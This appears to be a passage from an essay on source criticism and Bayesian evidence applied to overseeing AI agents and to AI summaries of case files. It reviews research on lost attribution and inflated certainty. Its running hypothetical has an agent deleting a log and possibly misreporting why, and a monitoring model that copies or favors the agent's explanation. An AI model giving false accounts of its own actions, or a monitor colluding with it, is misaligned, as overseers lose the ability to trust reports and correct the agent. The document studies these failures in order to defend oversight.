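A forger can attach the names of respected transmitters to an invented text, so a chain alone is not proof. Scholars therefore also compared different chains for the same report, and modern historians still argue about how many of the earliest links are genuine. Honest transmitters also make mistakes. Bloch (1941) recalled a night march during the First World War in which soldiers passed the warning "Look out! Shell holes to the left" down the line. The last man heard "Go to the left", stepped left, and fell into a hole.

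### Internal criticism

Once historians know where a document comes from, they still have to decide which of its claims to believe. Langlois and Seignobos break this into three questions: what the author meant, whether the author believed it, and whether the author was in a position to know.

Historians judge an author's sincerity by looking for reasons to mislead. The author may want a practical advantage, favor a party or a country, or want to look important. Sometimes an official form practically requires a false statement. Bloch recalled backdating his signature on a report on the orders of a large government department. A statement against the author's interest is more believable, but only if the historian knows what the author thought that interest was. Charles IX of France took responsibility for the St. Bartholomew's Day massacre, which looks like a confession but was a false boast.

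Historians judge a document's accuracy by asking whether its author could see what happened, was paying attention and wrote it down at once. They also ask whether the author inferred the fact instead of observing it, or was answering a leading question. Bloch cites a study of the trials of the Templars, a medieval religious order. Prisoners from different houses confessed to the same crimes when the same inquisitor questioned them, while prisoners from one house gave different confessions to different inquisitors. The inquisitors were evidently supplying the answers. An overseer reading an agent's explanation would likewise want to see the question that prompted it.

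The handbook warns that a confident tone and plenty of detail show nothing about accuracy. The analysts who trusted Curveball because his descriptions were so detailed made this mistake.

Historians must also judge each statement separately. A record of a sale may give the right price but the wrong date. Bloch argues that no witness is equally reliable on every subject, so historians should not sort authors into good and bad and accept everything the good ones wrote. Bloch would trust a doctor more about a patient's condition than about the furniture in the patient's room, because the doctor examined the patient but barely glanced at the furniture.

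Source criticism adds most to a grade when a source is more reliable on some subjects than others. A single letter for the doctor would be too low for what he says about the patient and too high for what he says about the furniture. Separate grades for different subjects, as Samet suggested, would help, but readers still wouldn't know whether the doctor was tired or had an interest in the answer that day. In the log-file case, the agent might be very reliable about which commands it ran and much less so about why. To have a chance of telling its reliable claims from the others, a reader needs to know the author and the circumstances as well as the grade.

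Langlois and Seignobos think that when only one witness supports a fact, historians should attribute it to that witness, as in "Thucydides states," and not assert it themselves. They complain that historians rarely do this, which makes events known from one writer look more certain than events on which hundreds of witnesses disagree.

### Primary and secondary sources

Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Quellenkritik Überblick*, another teaching sheet, describes primary sources as close to the event and gives secondhand reports as an example of secondary ones. English-speaking historians more often use "primary" for material from the period they are studying and "secondary" for later works about it. Under either definition, whether a source counts as primary or secondary depends on the question the historian is asking.

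A charter attributed to Charlemagne for the church at Aachen is a forgery, so it is no use as a record of what he granted. But if, as Bloch suggests, people around the emperor Frederick Barbarossa forged it more than three centuries later to support his ambitions, it is a primary source on those ambitions. A document can also mix firsthand and secondhand material. A general's account of a battle is firsthand where he describes what he saw and secondhand where he repeats what his officers told him.

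The monitoring model's note in the log-file case is a primary source on what that model concluded and a secondary source on why the agent deleted the file. An overseer investigating the agent should give the note little weight, but one investigating why the monitoring failed should start with it.

The Bochum sheet also separates remains, which are direct traces of what happened, from tradition, which somebody wrote to inform others. The operating system's record is closer to remains, and the agent's explanation is closer to tradition. An author usually has fewer opportunities to shape the story in remains, though they can still mislead.

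### How experts and students read

Sam Wineburg's 1991 study *Historical Problem Solving* found that historians do read this way. Eight historians and eight high school seniors thought aloud as they read documents about the battle of Lexington, which opened the American Revolutionary War. The historians looked at who had written a document before reading it 98% of the time, compared with 31% for the students. Some of the historians specialized in very different subjects, so the habit did not depend on knowing the period. The students also trusted a textbook excerpt far more than the historians did. The study had only sixteen participants, so the exact percentages matter less than the size of the gap.

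But the habit did not carry over well to the internet. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and Sarah McGrew gave online tasks to ten historians, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates. One task was to compare the websites of the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for American pediatricians, and the American College of Pediatricians, a much smaller group that broke away from it over a political dispute. All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy's site more reliable, but only half the historians and a fifth of the students did.

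The historians and students mostly stayed on the page and were impressed by its logo, references and professional appearance. The fact-checkers left almost immediately and searched for what others had written about the organization, which was faster and more accurate. An overseer can do the same only if the summary identifies its sources, because careful reading can't reveal an author whom the summarizer left out.

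### Language models and source criticism

In the most informative recent test of language models, *Lost in Historical Time?*, Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) gave eight models Poland's national school-leaving exams in history from 2023, 2024 and 2025. The exams consist of questions about texts, pictures and tables, plus an essay. The models answered every question three times, and an experienced examiner checked the marks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 96.6%, while human candidates averaged 44.1%.

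On the hardest question, six of the eight models failed every time. They tried to put sources in chronological order by comparing what the sources described, without considering when and in what circumstances the authors had written. For example, a chronicle written in 1400 about events in 900 is a later document than an eyewitness report from 1100, even though it describes earlier events. Another question asked which of three documents came first. Both Gemini models and Grok 4 got full marks on every attempt, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model overall, scored zero on all three attempts.

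These failures involve only a handful of questions, and newer models may not repeat them. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered both questions correctly, so the problem is not common to all language models. Still, a very high overall score did not guarantee that a model would check who wrote a document and when.

Other tests found related weaknesses. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026), which is based on the Chinese imperial examinations, found that models were generally weak at reasoning from evidence and often reached conclusions without a complete chain of support. In *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, Hutchinson (2026) compared five history tests and found that performance fell sharply when questions were open-ended, covered the wider world or were unlikely to have appeared in training data. Hutchinson's conclusion that historical reasoning was beyond the leading models now looks too strong, because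 models did well on the open-ended Polish exams. However, those exams were available online, and the models may have trained on them.

Some errors may come from what people give the model. In *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026), people and models labeled passages from early English books and sometimes disagreed. The paper examines examples of disagreement using the books and their historical background, and shows that even recent models had misread the passages. But the models had received only the passages, without the author, the date or the rest of the book, so they had little to apply source criticism to.

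## Calculating what source information is worth

Probability theory can be used to calculate how much less a reader should believe three witnesses who all turn out to rely on one source. Historians can use source criticism to establish that the witnesses share a source, but it gives no figure for the effect. Probability theory can also be used to calculate how much a source's interest in the outcome should matter, and how much information a report loses as it passes from one person or program to the next.

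### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.20 is the same as odds of 0.20/0.80, or 1 to 4. Bayes' rule tells a reader how to revise the odds when a report arrives:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose agents who delete a file as routine cleanup say so 60% of the time, and agents who delete it for some other reason give the same explanation 20% of the time. The ratio is 3, so the explanation triples the odds of routine cleanup. A report with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however confident it sounds, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

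The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) illustrates the ratio with a medical test, where it is the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate. For a witness, these are the hit rate (how often the witness reports a claim when it is true) and the false-alarm rate (how often the witness reports it when it is false). According to the entry, people who start with different odds can still agree on how strongly a claim predicts the evidence. A suspicious overseer and a trusting one could both accept a ratio of 3 and multiply their own starting odds by it.

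### The log-file case in numbers

Let the claim be that the deletion was routine cleanup, and let the overseer start with odds of 1 to 4. The ratios below are only illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Item 1, the operating system's record, has a ratio of 1, because the system would have logged the command whatever the agent's motive. The result then depends on how the overseer treats the other four items:

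| Treatment of the evidence | Calculation | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items 2, 3 and 4 are independent reports, ratio 3 each | 1/4 × 3 × 3 × 3 | 6.75 | 0.87 |
| They are one report and two copies | 1/4 × 3 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| The one report comes from an interested agent, ratio 1.5 | 1/4 × 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.27 |
| The disk record counts against it, ratio 1/3 | 1/4 × 1.5 × 1/3 | 0.125 | 0.11 |

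The second and third rows use the same claims as the first and differ only in the information about their sources, which changes routine cleanup from very likely to fairly unlikely. Counting the copies as independent reports has the largest effect, multiplying the odds of routine cleanup by nine. An overseer who saw the disk record but still took items 2, 3 and 4 for independent reports would put the probability of routine cleanup at 0.69.

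The agent's interest lowers the ratio because an agent with something to hide would also benefit from being believed. If such agents claim to be freeing disk space 40% of the time instead of 20%, the ratio drops from 3 to 1.5, and the explanation still counts slightly in the agent's favor.

These results depend on the ratios. If each report had a ratio of 2, three independent reports would give 0.67 and one report with two copies would give 0.33. The gap is smaller, but the overseer would still reach opposite conclusions in the two cases.

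Facts such as "the monitoring model saw only the agent's statement" are what the evidence scholar David Schum called ancillary evidence, which is evidence about the strength of other evidence. They don't bear directly on the deletion, but such evidence can make up most of a case. In *Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence*, Schum (1999) described his analysis with Jay Kadane of the case against Sacco and Vanzetti, two anarchists whom Massachusetts executed for murder in 1927. Of 395 items of evidence from the trial and afterwards, they judged 164 directly relevant to what the prosecution had to prove and the other 231 ancillary. A summarizer that kept only direct evidence would have dropped more than half of the file.

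### Copies and partial copies

Multiplying ratios is legitimate only if the reports are independent once the truth of the claim is fixed. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, state the condition exactly. Each source has a probability p of reporting something if it is true and a smaller probability q of reporting it if it is false. For the sources to be independent, these probabilities must stay the same whatever the other sources report. When n equally reliable sources make the same claim, the probability that it is true becomes

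P = a / (a + (1 − a)(q/p)ⁿ)

where a is the starting probability. With a = 0.20, q/p = 1/3 and n = 3, this gives the 0.87 in the table. The formula is correct, but it doesn't apply to the log-file case, because the monitoring note and the engineer's message depend on what the agent said.

Schum and Martin (1982), in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, work out the ratio of a second report given the first when the reports depend on one another. This ratio can be close to 1 for two reasons. If the first witness is perfectly credible, the reader already knows what the second has to say. If the first witness told the second what to say, the second report would have been the same whether or not it was true. The second reason applies in the log-file case, where the monitoring note and the engineer's message each have a ratio of 1 once the overseer has the agent's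 statement.

Often the overseer only suspects that the monitoring model copied the agent's explanation. Suppose the monitor repeats that explanation four times in five and otherwise makes its own check. When it checks, it finds "routine cleanup" 60% of the time if that is true and 20% if it is false. If the agent has claimed "routine cleanup", the probability that the monitor's note matches is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92 if the claim is true and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, compared with 3 for a monitor that always checks. If the summary included the fact that this note came from the monitor's own check, the ratio would return to 3.

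*Testimony* (2003), a chapter of Bovens and Hartmann's book *Bayesian Epistemology*, deals with reports that seem "too odd not to be true". When several independent witnesses agree, an implausible report can become more credible than a plausible one, because witnesses who are guessing are unlikely to pick the same odd answer from many possible ones. Bloch made a similar argument about descriptions of Waterloo, but he used the unlikely match to detect copying. A reader therefore has to rule out copying before counting the match as support for the story.

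### Revising trust in the source

So far the overseer has known each source's ratio in advance. In practice, a surprising report should also make a reader question the source's reliability. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, examine a model by Bovens and Hartmann in which the reader revises belief in the claim and trust in the source together. The reader doesn't know whether the source is perfectly reliable or a randomizer, whose answers have nothing to do with the truth.

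Suppose the overseer thinks a source is equally likely to be truthful or a randomizer, and that a randomizer reports "routine cleanup" half the time. If the claim is true, the probability of the report is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If it is false, only a randomizer would make the report, so the probability is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The ratio is 3, as in the first row of the table. Trust in the source falls from 0.50 to 0.29, because the claim was unlikely to begin with and only a randomizer makes false reports.

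The model can also represent the agent's interest. Suppose an unreliable agent would *always* claim routine cleanup, and the overseer sees a one in three chance that the agent is reliable. The ratio is then 1.5. The overseer's trust in the agent falls to 0.09 after the agent's statement and to 0.04 after the disk record. The overseer should remember this lower trust when the agent next explains itself, but a summary that covers only the deletion won't include it.

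Real sources are rarely perfect or completely random, and the basic model doesn't allow for a source that systematically lies. Merdes and colleagues compare it with a model by the philosopher Erik Olsson that allows for liars, but in Olsson's model a reader's starting beliefs can determine whether a report counts for or against a claim. After simulating both models, they conclude that neither solves the problem of building knowledge from sources of unknown reliability. A reader who can't check a source's past reports therefore has good reason to want a track record from someone who has checked them.

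### What each relay costs

The same approach can measure what hearsay loses. Suppose a witness says "yes" 90% of the time when a claim is true and 10% of the time when it is false, a ratio of 9. The overseer hears only from a relay, who reverses one message in ten. A "yes" can reach the overseer because the witness said "yes" and the relay repeated it, or because the witness said "no" and the relay reversed it. The hit rate h and false-alarm rate f therefore become

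h′ = h·a + (1 − h)·b

f′ = f·a + (1 − f)·b

Here a is the chance that the relay passes on a "yes" as "yes", and b is the chance that it turns a "no" into a "yes". With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the new hit rate is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 and the new false-alarm rate is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. For a second relay, the overseer puts these results back into the formula:

| Relays | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Ratio | Probability, starting from 1 to 4 |
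|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9.0 | 0.69 |
| One | 0.82 | 0.18 | 4.6 | 0.53 |
| Two | 0.76 | 0.24 | 3.1 | 0.44 |

With enough relays of this kind, the ratio approaches 1 and the report loses nearly all its value as evidence. The formula assumes that a relay has the same error rate whether or not the claim is true. A relay with an interest in the outcome may err more often in one case than in the other. Schum and Martin's more general version uses separate error rates for true and false claims.

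Strong evidence loses far more than weak evidence. The same relay would cut a ratio of 99 (0.99/0.01) to about 8, but a ratio of 1.5 (0.6/0.4) only to about 1.4. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensic work, helps explain this with a "lie factor": the chance that a witness reports evidence that doesn't exist, divided by the chance that the witness correctly reports evidence that does. A report's ratio can't exceed one divided by the lie factor. The lie factor for this relay is 1/9, so even conclusive evidence would have a ratio of at most 9 after passing through it.

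People find this hard to judge. Johnson (1974), in *The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference*, asked 22 American soldiers to guess which of two urns colored balls had come from, using reports from agents who lied at known rates. Johnson excluded one soldier, and 20 of the other 21 described multiplying the odds by the agent's reliability. For a ball that favors one urn by 19 to 1, reported by an agent who is right 60% of the time, this method gives odds of 11.4 to 1, but the correct odds are about 1.4 to 1. The soldiers' answers were often more cautious than their method implied, but were generally too confident for the least reliable agents.

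A summarizer is one more relay. It can reverse a message, for instance by losing a "not", but it can also omit a claim or invent one, and these errors have different effects. The original witness had a ratio of 9. If a summarizer leaves out the witness's "yes" one time in five but never invents one, both rates fall by a fifth, to 0.72 and 0.08, so the ratio for a "yes" that does appear is still 9. If it passes on every "yes" but also turns one "no" in ten into a "yes", the ratio falls to about 4.8. Omissions can still mislead the overseer by removing evidence. In the log-file case, a summarizer that left out the disk record would leave the overseer at 0.27 instead of 0.11.

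This is also why the order of a chain can matter. Suppose one witness often invents things (hit rate 0.9, false-alarm rate 0.2) and another often misses things but almost never invents them (0.6 and 0.01). The final report has a ratio of about 4.2 if the inventive witness comes first, but only about 3.0 if that witness comes last, because nobody further along can filter out the inventions. A summarizer is usually in that last position. Phillips and Hahn (2025), in *Order Effects in Evidence Chains*, asked ordinary people what happens when two witnesses of different reliability swap places in a chain of hearsay. About half thought the order made no difference, and only a quarter picked the better order.

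Schum and Martin also ask whether the original source of a hearsay statement said anything at all, since the person repeating it may have made it up. A summarizer can do the same by attributing an invented statement to a real engineer. An overseer who can open the engineer's message doesn't have to estimate how often that happens, because they can read what the engineer wrote without relying on the summarizer.

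### When a summary is sufficient

A summary is sufficient if a reader can reach the same conclusion from it as from the full evidence. Suppose somebody tosses a coin a hundred times to find out how often it lands heads. If the tosses are independent, the number of heads is sufficient, and the reader gains nothing from knowing the order of the tosses. If each toss might influence the next, the reader also needs information about the order.

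In the log-file case, the combined ratio is 1.5 × 1/3 = 1/2. An overseer who accepts both figures needs only this ratio to update their own odds. Starting odds of 1 to 4 give a probability of 0.11, and even odds give 0.33. Reporting only the probability 0.11 is less useful, because a reader who started from even odds would need to know the summarizer's starting odds to replace them with their own. *Adams Conditioning and Likelihood Ratio Transfer Mediated Inference* (2016) studies how one party can pass evidence to another in this way, and concludes that the ratio provides about as much useful information as the two probabilities behind it.

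But this stops being true if the reader has to allow for errors by another relay, because a single figure for the strength of the evidence doesn't show how rare the event is. Schum and Martin note that 0.40/0.10 and 0.04/0.01 both equal 4, although the second pair describes a much rarer event. If a witness with a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 reports the event, the first pair gives a ratio of 2.3 and the second only 1.2, because most reports of the rare event would be false alarms.

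Whether a summary is sufficient also depends on the reader and the question. If overseers might disagree about the agent's honesty, the summary has to keep the agent's statement separate from the disk record so that each overseer can apply their own ratio. If the question is why the agent deleted the file, a summarizer could leave out the monitoring note and the engineer's message, since both have a ratio of 1 once the agent's statement is known. An overseer would need them only to investigate the monitoring itself.

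### One probability in place of the sources

A summarizer that can do these calculations could report only "routine cleanup: 0.11" and leave out the sources, much as Samet wanted Army officers to do. If the model is well calibrated, so that about 11% of the claims it rates at 0.11 are true, it might well do better than an overseer who multiplies odds by reliability, or who counts repeated testimony twice, as Schum and Martin's participants tended to do when they judged a body of evidence as a whole.

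This argument works if the overseer agrees with the model about how far to trust each source and has no other relevant information. The probability is then enough to decide what to do about the deletion, and the details would only give the overseer a chance to make mistakes.

It fails if the overseer trusts the sources differently. Suppose the overseer has checked many of this agent's explanations and found them honest, so the agent's statement should get a ratio of 6, not 1.5. The probability should then be 0.33. The overseer can't correct 0.11 to 0.33 without knowing that the model used the agent's statement and what ratio it applied.

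A similar problem arises when the overseer has formed a separate opinion. Suppose the overseer and the model both started from 0.2, and the overseer's estimate is now 0.4 while the model's is 0.3. If the model saw everything the overseer saw and more, the overseer should adopt 0.3. If they looked at independent evidence, the overseer should combine the two updates, which gives 0.53. The overseer can't tell from the two estimates alone whether the right answer is above or below one half.

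Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove a general result of this kind in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. Any fixed rule that turns several calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer does worse than the *least* accurate forecaster in some situations, unless it essentially always follows the same forecaster. The only exception is when a forecaster is completely certain. Methods that combine forecasts successfully rely on independence, or on data about how the forecasters' predictions and the outcomes are related. Source information can help because it shows which evidence the overseer and the model share.

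Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, reach a related conclusion about people who receive a model's confidence along with its prediction. A sensible person relies on a claim more when the model's confidence rises. They prove that in some situations, nobody who follows this principle can make the best decisions, even if the model is perfectly calibrated. The model's probabilities may be right on average but wrong for the cases in which a person already has a particular level of confidence. They propose calibrating the model separately for each level of the person's confidence, which requires data on what the person believed beforehand. Both theorems show that a single probability can fail, but they don't show that it usually does.

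The argument also fails when the model may be biased. Suppose it reports a probability of 0.9 that the claim of routine cleanup is true. When working properly, it reports 0.9 in 72% of cases where the claim is true and 2% where it is false, which is well calibrated for a starting probability of 0.20. Now suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the model favors the agent and would report 0.9 whatever the evidence. The rates become 0.748 and 0.118, their ratio falls from 36 to 6.3, and the overseer should assign the claim a probability of only 0.61. A good calibration record doesn't rule out this bias if it comes from cases in which the model had no reason to favor anyone. With the sources, the overseer could at least check the disk record.

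New facts about a source may also arrive after the model has reported. If the disk record turns out to come from a different server, the overseer should remove the record's ratio of 1/3, which raises the probability from 0.11 to 0.27. The overseer could ask the model to recalculate if the model and the case file are still available, but would first have to realize that the news mattered, and couldn't tell that from the probability alone.

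## How summarizing removes information about sources

The facts that lowered the probability of routine cleanup from 0.87 to 0.11 fit in a sentence or two. A summarizing system can lose them at several points between the case file and the overseer, often without any single step looking like a mistake.

### Selecting the documents

The first step, the search, determines which sources can appear in the summary. If the search in the log-file case ranks the disk record too low, the summary will lack the line "A disk record shows ample free space," and the overseer will have no way to tell that anything is missing.

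The selection can also change without notice. Klonick and DiResta (2026), in *Invisible Source Skew*, give the example of Reddit, a large discussion site that ChatGPT often cited. According to the analytics company Promptwatch, Reddit received 3.83% of the citations in ChatGPT's search answers from July 18 to August 7, 2026, but only 0.52% from August 14 to 17. Nobody outside OpenAI knows why. Reddit's share had already fallen from about 10% to 2% in September 2025. Outside analysts took weeks to suggest one possible explanation for that earlier drop, which was that Google had stopped letting automated tools fetch 100 search results at once. People who asked ChatGPT the same question in July and in late August may have received answers based on different sources.

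A source can also stay in the selection after it stops being reliable. Grokipedia is an AI-written encyclopedia run by Elon Musk's company xAI. Klonick and DiResta report that it had apparently not updated an article since April 24, 2026, and that more than 13,000 suggested corrections were stuck in its queue. One analysis estimated that AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times. Readers can tell from a link to Grokipedia where a claim came from, but not whether its articles are still being corrected. In the log-file case, the equivalent would be a disk record from a gauge that stopped updating months before the deletion.

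### Cutting documents into passages

A document's title, author and date are usually at the top. When software splits the document into passages, only the first passage contains them, unless the system copies them onto the others. Suppose a monitoring model's note begins "Input: agent's statement only" and ends, two pages later, "Result: routine cleanup." If the search returns only the last passage, the summarizer receives the result without the information that it was based only on the agent's statement. Telling the summarizer to be careful can't help, because that information is not in its input.

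*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) provides some evidence of what this step can remove. The study shortened transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos in different ways and counted hedges, expressions that make a statement less certain. Retrieving selected passages lowered the rate of conversational hedges and of hedges overall. Summarizing with a model also removed conversational hedges, but made formal ones slightly more common.

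Hedges in conversation can help listeners judge how much a speaker knows. If the engineer in the log-file case wrote "I guess it was just routine cleanup?", "I guess" and the question mark are the best evidence in the message that the engineer hadn't checked.

### Merging reports

When several passages make the same point, a summarizer usually combines them. "The monitoring model classed the deletion as routine cleanup" and "An engineer described it as routine cleanup" become "Reports describe the deletion as routine cleanup." The overseer can no longer tell who made the reports or whether one copied the other.

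Merging is riskier when the sources disagree. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026), a paper on financial analysis, cites earlier findings that summaries of opinions can strengthen the majority view and weaken the minority one, and that models may settle a disagreement without mentioning it. In the log-file case, the majority consists of one statement and two copies of it, so a summarizer that favored the majority would favor that statement because it had been copied.

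### Turning testimony into fact

A model that shortens "The agent says it was freeing disk space" to "It was freeing disk space" saves three words but presents the agent's claim about its own actions as fact.

Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL-SUMMER*, measured how often summaries present something a speaker said as though it were true. They had Meta's openly available Llama 3.3 70B summarize conversations between people and an AI assistant, and told it to stay faithful to the conversation. Trained annotators checked 192 of the summaries and found at least one sentence with this error in 20.8% of them. These sentences tended to come near the beginning of the summary.

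Ramnath and colleagues give an example that is very close to the log-file case. An assistant says that it is looking up a recipe, and the summary states that the assistant began looking up a recipe, though the summarizer can't know whether it did. They call this viewpoint distortion and don't count it as hallucination, the usual term for content that a model makes up. They consider it acceptable when little is at stake, but a problem in cases such as a conversation between a bank customer and a bank agent. It is clearly also a problem in an investigation of an AI agent's conduct.

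Very few studies measure lost attribution directly. *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?* (2026) compares models' summaries of real events with their retellings of the same events as stories. It found that "laundering attribution" was common in both and more common in the summaries. Llama 3.3 is now an old model, and neither study tracks whether a summary preserves the fact that one report derives from another. In the log-file case, that fact made the largest difference to the odds.

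### Widening the claim

There is much more evidence on a related change, in which a summary keeps a claim but makes it broader or more certain than it was in the source. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, ran a large test of this. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of them summaries of scientific abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. Two experts looked for three kinds of broad conclusion in both the originals and the summaries. These are the kinds, with invented examples from the log-file case:

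| Change | Original | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| A specific case becomes a general rule | The agent said it deleted this log to free disk space | The agent deletes logs to free disk space |
| Past tense becomes present tense | A disk record showed ample free space | The disk has ample free space |
| A description becomes a recommendation | The monitoring model classed the deletion as routine | The deletion needs no investigation |

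Peters and Chin-Yee counted a summary as overgeneralized if it contained a broad conclusion and the original contained none. They did not judge whether the broader claim was true, so some of the changes they counted may be harmless. But each change separates a claim from the particular observation behind it. In the first row, the summary presents one explanation for one deletion as a habit, and an overseer might well count that habit in the agent's favor.

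Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. When models were given a simple request to summarize the abstracts, broad conclusions appeared in 31 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries, 46 of DeepSeek's, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's and 89 of Llama 3.3 70B's. The increase for the Claude models was not statistically significant.

People also exaggerate when they summarize research, so Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries of 100 full medical articles by three of the models (GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek) with summaries by human experts. The expert summaries came from *NEJM Journal Watch*, which doctors use to keep up with research. The odds that a model's summary contained a broad conclusion were nearly five times the odds for an expert's. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles themselves in this respect. However, these experts were writing for other experts,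 and a university press office might have exaggerated more.

When the prompt told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds that a summary would contain a broad conclusion nearly doubled overall. The number of summaries with broad conclusions rose from 46 to 87 for DeepSeek and from 65 to 80 for ChatGPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, falling from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, just as telling people not to think of something can make them think of it, but they did not test this.

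The newest models in that study date from early 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated it on current ones. The closest thing to a replication is by Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, who tested how well models preserve a claim's level of certainty. They asked models to rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, then had another model, GPT-5.4-mini, judge which version sounded more certain. These are the results for the largest model they tested from each of three companies, when the task was to rewrite a scientific finding as news:

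| Model | Certainty changed | More certain | Less certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 15% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 32% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70% | 50% | 20% |

All three models often changed the certainty of findings, but GPT-5.4 lowered it about twice as often as it raised it. In the main experiment, which used five mostly smaller models, most raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. News articles written by people about the same findings changed the certainty in only 24% of cases, although the journalists may have had other information.

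These figures are less exact than they look because certainty is hard to judge. Belem and colleagues also recruited people to judge it, and the 129 whose answers passed the quality checks agreed with one another only weakly. GPT-5.4-mini matched the group's average opinion better than a typical member did, so it was a reasonable judge. Certainty changed less often in whole documents, affecting 15% to 25% of the claims from academic abstracts and 2% to 5% of the sentences from medical reports.

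An instruction to preserve certainty helped only partly. When Belem and colleagues added it to two other instructions about faithfulness, increases and decreases in certainty were roughly balanced, but about 40% of the rewritten sentences still changed.

The two studies had conflicting results on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. Belem and colleagues found that the least random setting made changes in certainty more common. They measured different things with different models, so both may be right, but an overseer shouldn't count on a low temperature to preserve a source's caution.

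### Summarizing summaries

If a file is too long for the model, a system can summarize it in parts and then summarize the summaries. This is called recursive summarizing. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, used it at OpenAI to summarize whole novels with GPT-3, which could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. The procedure was as follows:

1. Software cut the book into passages of about 600 tokens, which gave around 200 passages for an average book.
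2. The model summarized each passage in at most 128 tokens. It also received its summaries of earlier passages as context.
3. Software joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarized each group.
4. The system repeated this with groups of up to eight summaries until only one was left, which usually took two more rounds.

The model worked from the author's own words only in step 2, and even there it lacked context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that the request is for a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal.

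The model learned which summaries were better from human raters who had not read the books. They compared each summary only with the text the model had received, which above the first level consisted of other summaries. This saved time, since reading and summarizing a book took more than 13 hours, over 50 times as long as one of these small tasks. But a rater would treat any error already in the input as correct. Wu and colleagues thought that letting raters consult the original might have reduced the build-up of errors, but this was impractical with the models they had.

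The same thing can happen to source information. Here is the monitoring note on its way through three rounds of summarizing:

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Original note | Input: agent's statement only. Result: routine cleanup. |
| First summary | Relying on the agent's statement, the monitoring model classed the deletion as routine cleanup. |
| Second summary | The monitoring model and an engineer both described the deletion as routine cleanup. |
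| Third summary | Two sources describe the deletion as routine cleanup. |

A rater who compared the third summary with the second would find nothing wrong. A rater who compared the second with the first might notice that "relying on the agent's statement" was missing, but might accept the omission because a summary has to leave something out.

For the final test, Wu and colleagues used 40 popular books from 2020 and had two people read each one in full, so they could compare the summaries with the book itself. These readers gave just over 5% of the best model's summaries a 6 out of 7, a score some human summaries also received, but on average they rated the model's summaries well below the human ones. Summaries of whole books also scored lower than summaries from any individual step, because errors from every level had added up.

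Readers complained most often and most seriously about attribution. The model credited characters with one another's actions and occasionally gave the hero the author's name. Wu and colleagues think joining summaries together probably made this worse. The same mistake in a case file could credit the agent's explanation to the engineer. Wu and colleagues' guidelines also told raters that summaries should leave out a book's publishing details, which makes sense for a novel but would remove the most useful part of a case file.

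Recursive summarizing has one advantage for provenance. If the system keeps all the intermediate summaries, a person can often trace a statement through them to the original passage. In the log-file case, the overseer could trace "two sources" back to "relying on the agent's statement" if they had access to the lower levels and a reason to look.

Current models can take in far more text than GPT-3, so many files no longer need this treatment. But AI agents now often pass summaries to one another, with much the same effect. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a short news article about a library renovation through 100 relays of Gemini 3.0 Flash, telling each one to share the important parts with the next. They repeated this 100 times and tracked 26 details, of which about nine survived on average. The town's name survived every time, but hedges typically disappeared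 after one relay and quotations within about three. Asking the last model to write for a human reader restored almost none of the lost details.

A hundred relays is far more than most real systems would use, but the early losses would matter in a chain of two or three. Ghafouri and Ferrara did not count attributions separately in this experiment, but they did count quotations and people's names, which readers largely rely on to know who said what. Only about a quarter to a half of the names survived.

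A second experiment used ten texts that made the same points with very different levels of confidence. After 100 relays, the cautious texts had become more certain and the overconfident ones less so, and all ten sounded moderately confident. In the log-file case, the agent's flat "I was freeing disk space" and the engineer's "I guess it was just routine cleanup?" might end up sounding equally sure. This flattening puts claims from different sources in a single voice and removes the cues that help readers tell them apart.

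A third text described three perspectives on data privacy, with phrases such as "one perspective emphasizes". By the end of the chain, fewer than one of the three perspectives remained on average. The texts had also shifted from presenting views that people hold to presenting general frameworks for understanding the issue, which aren't attributed to anyone.

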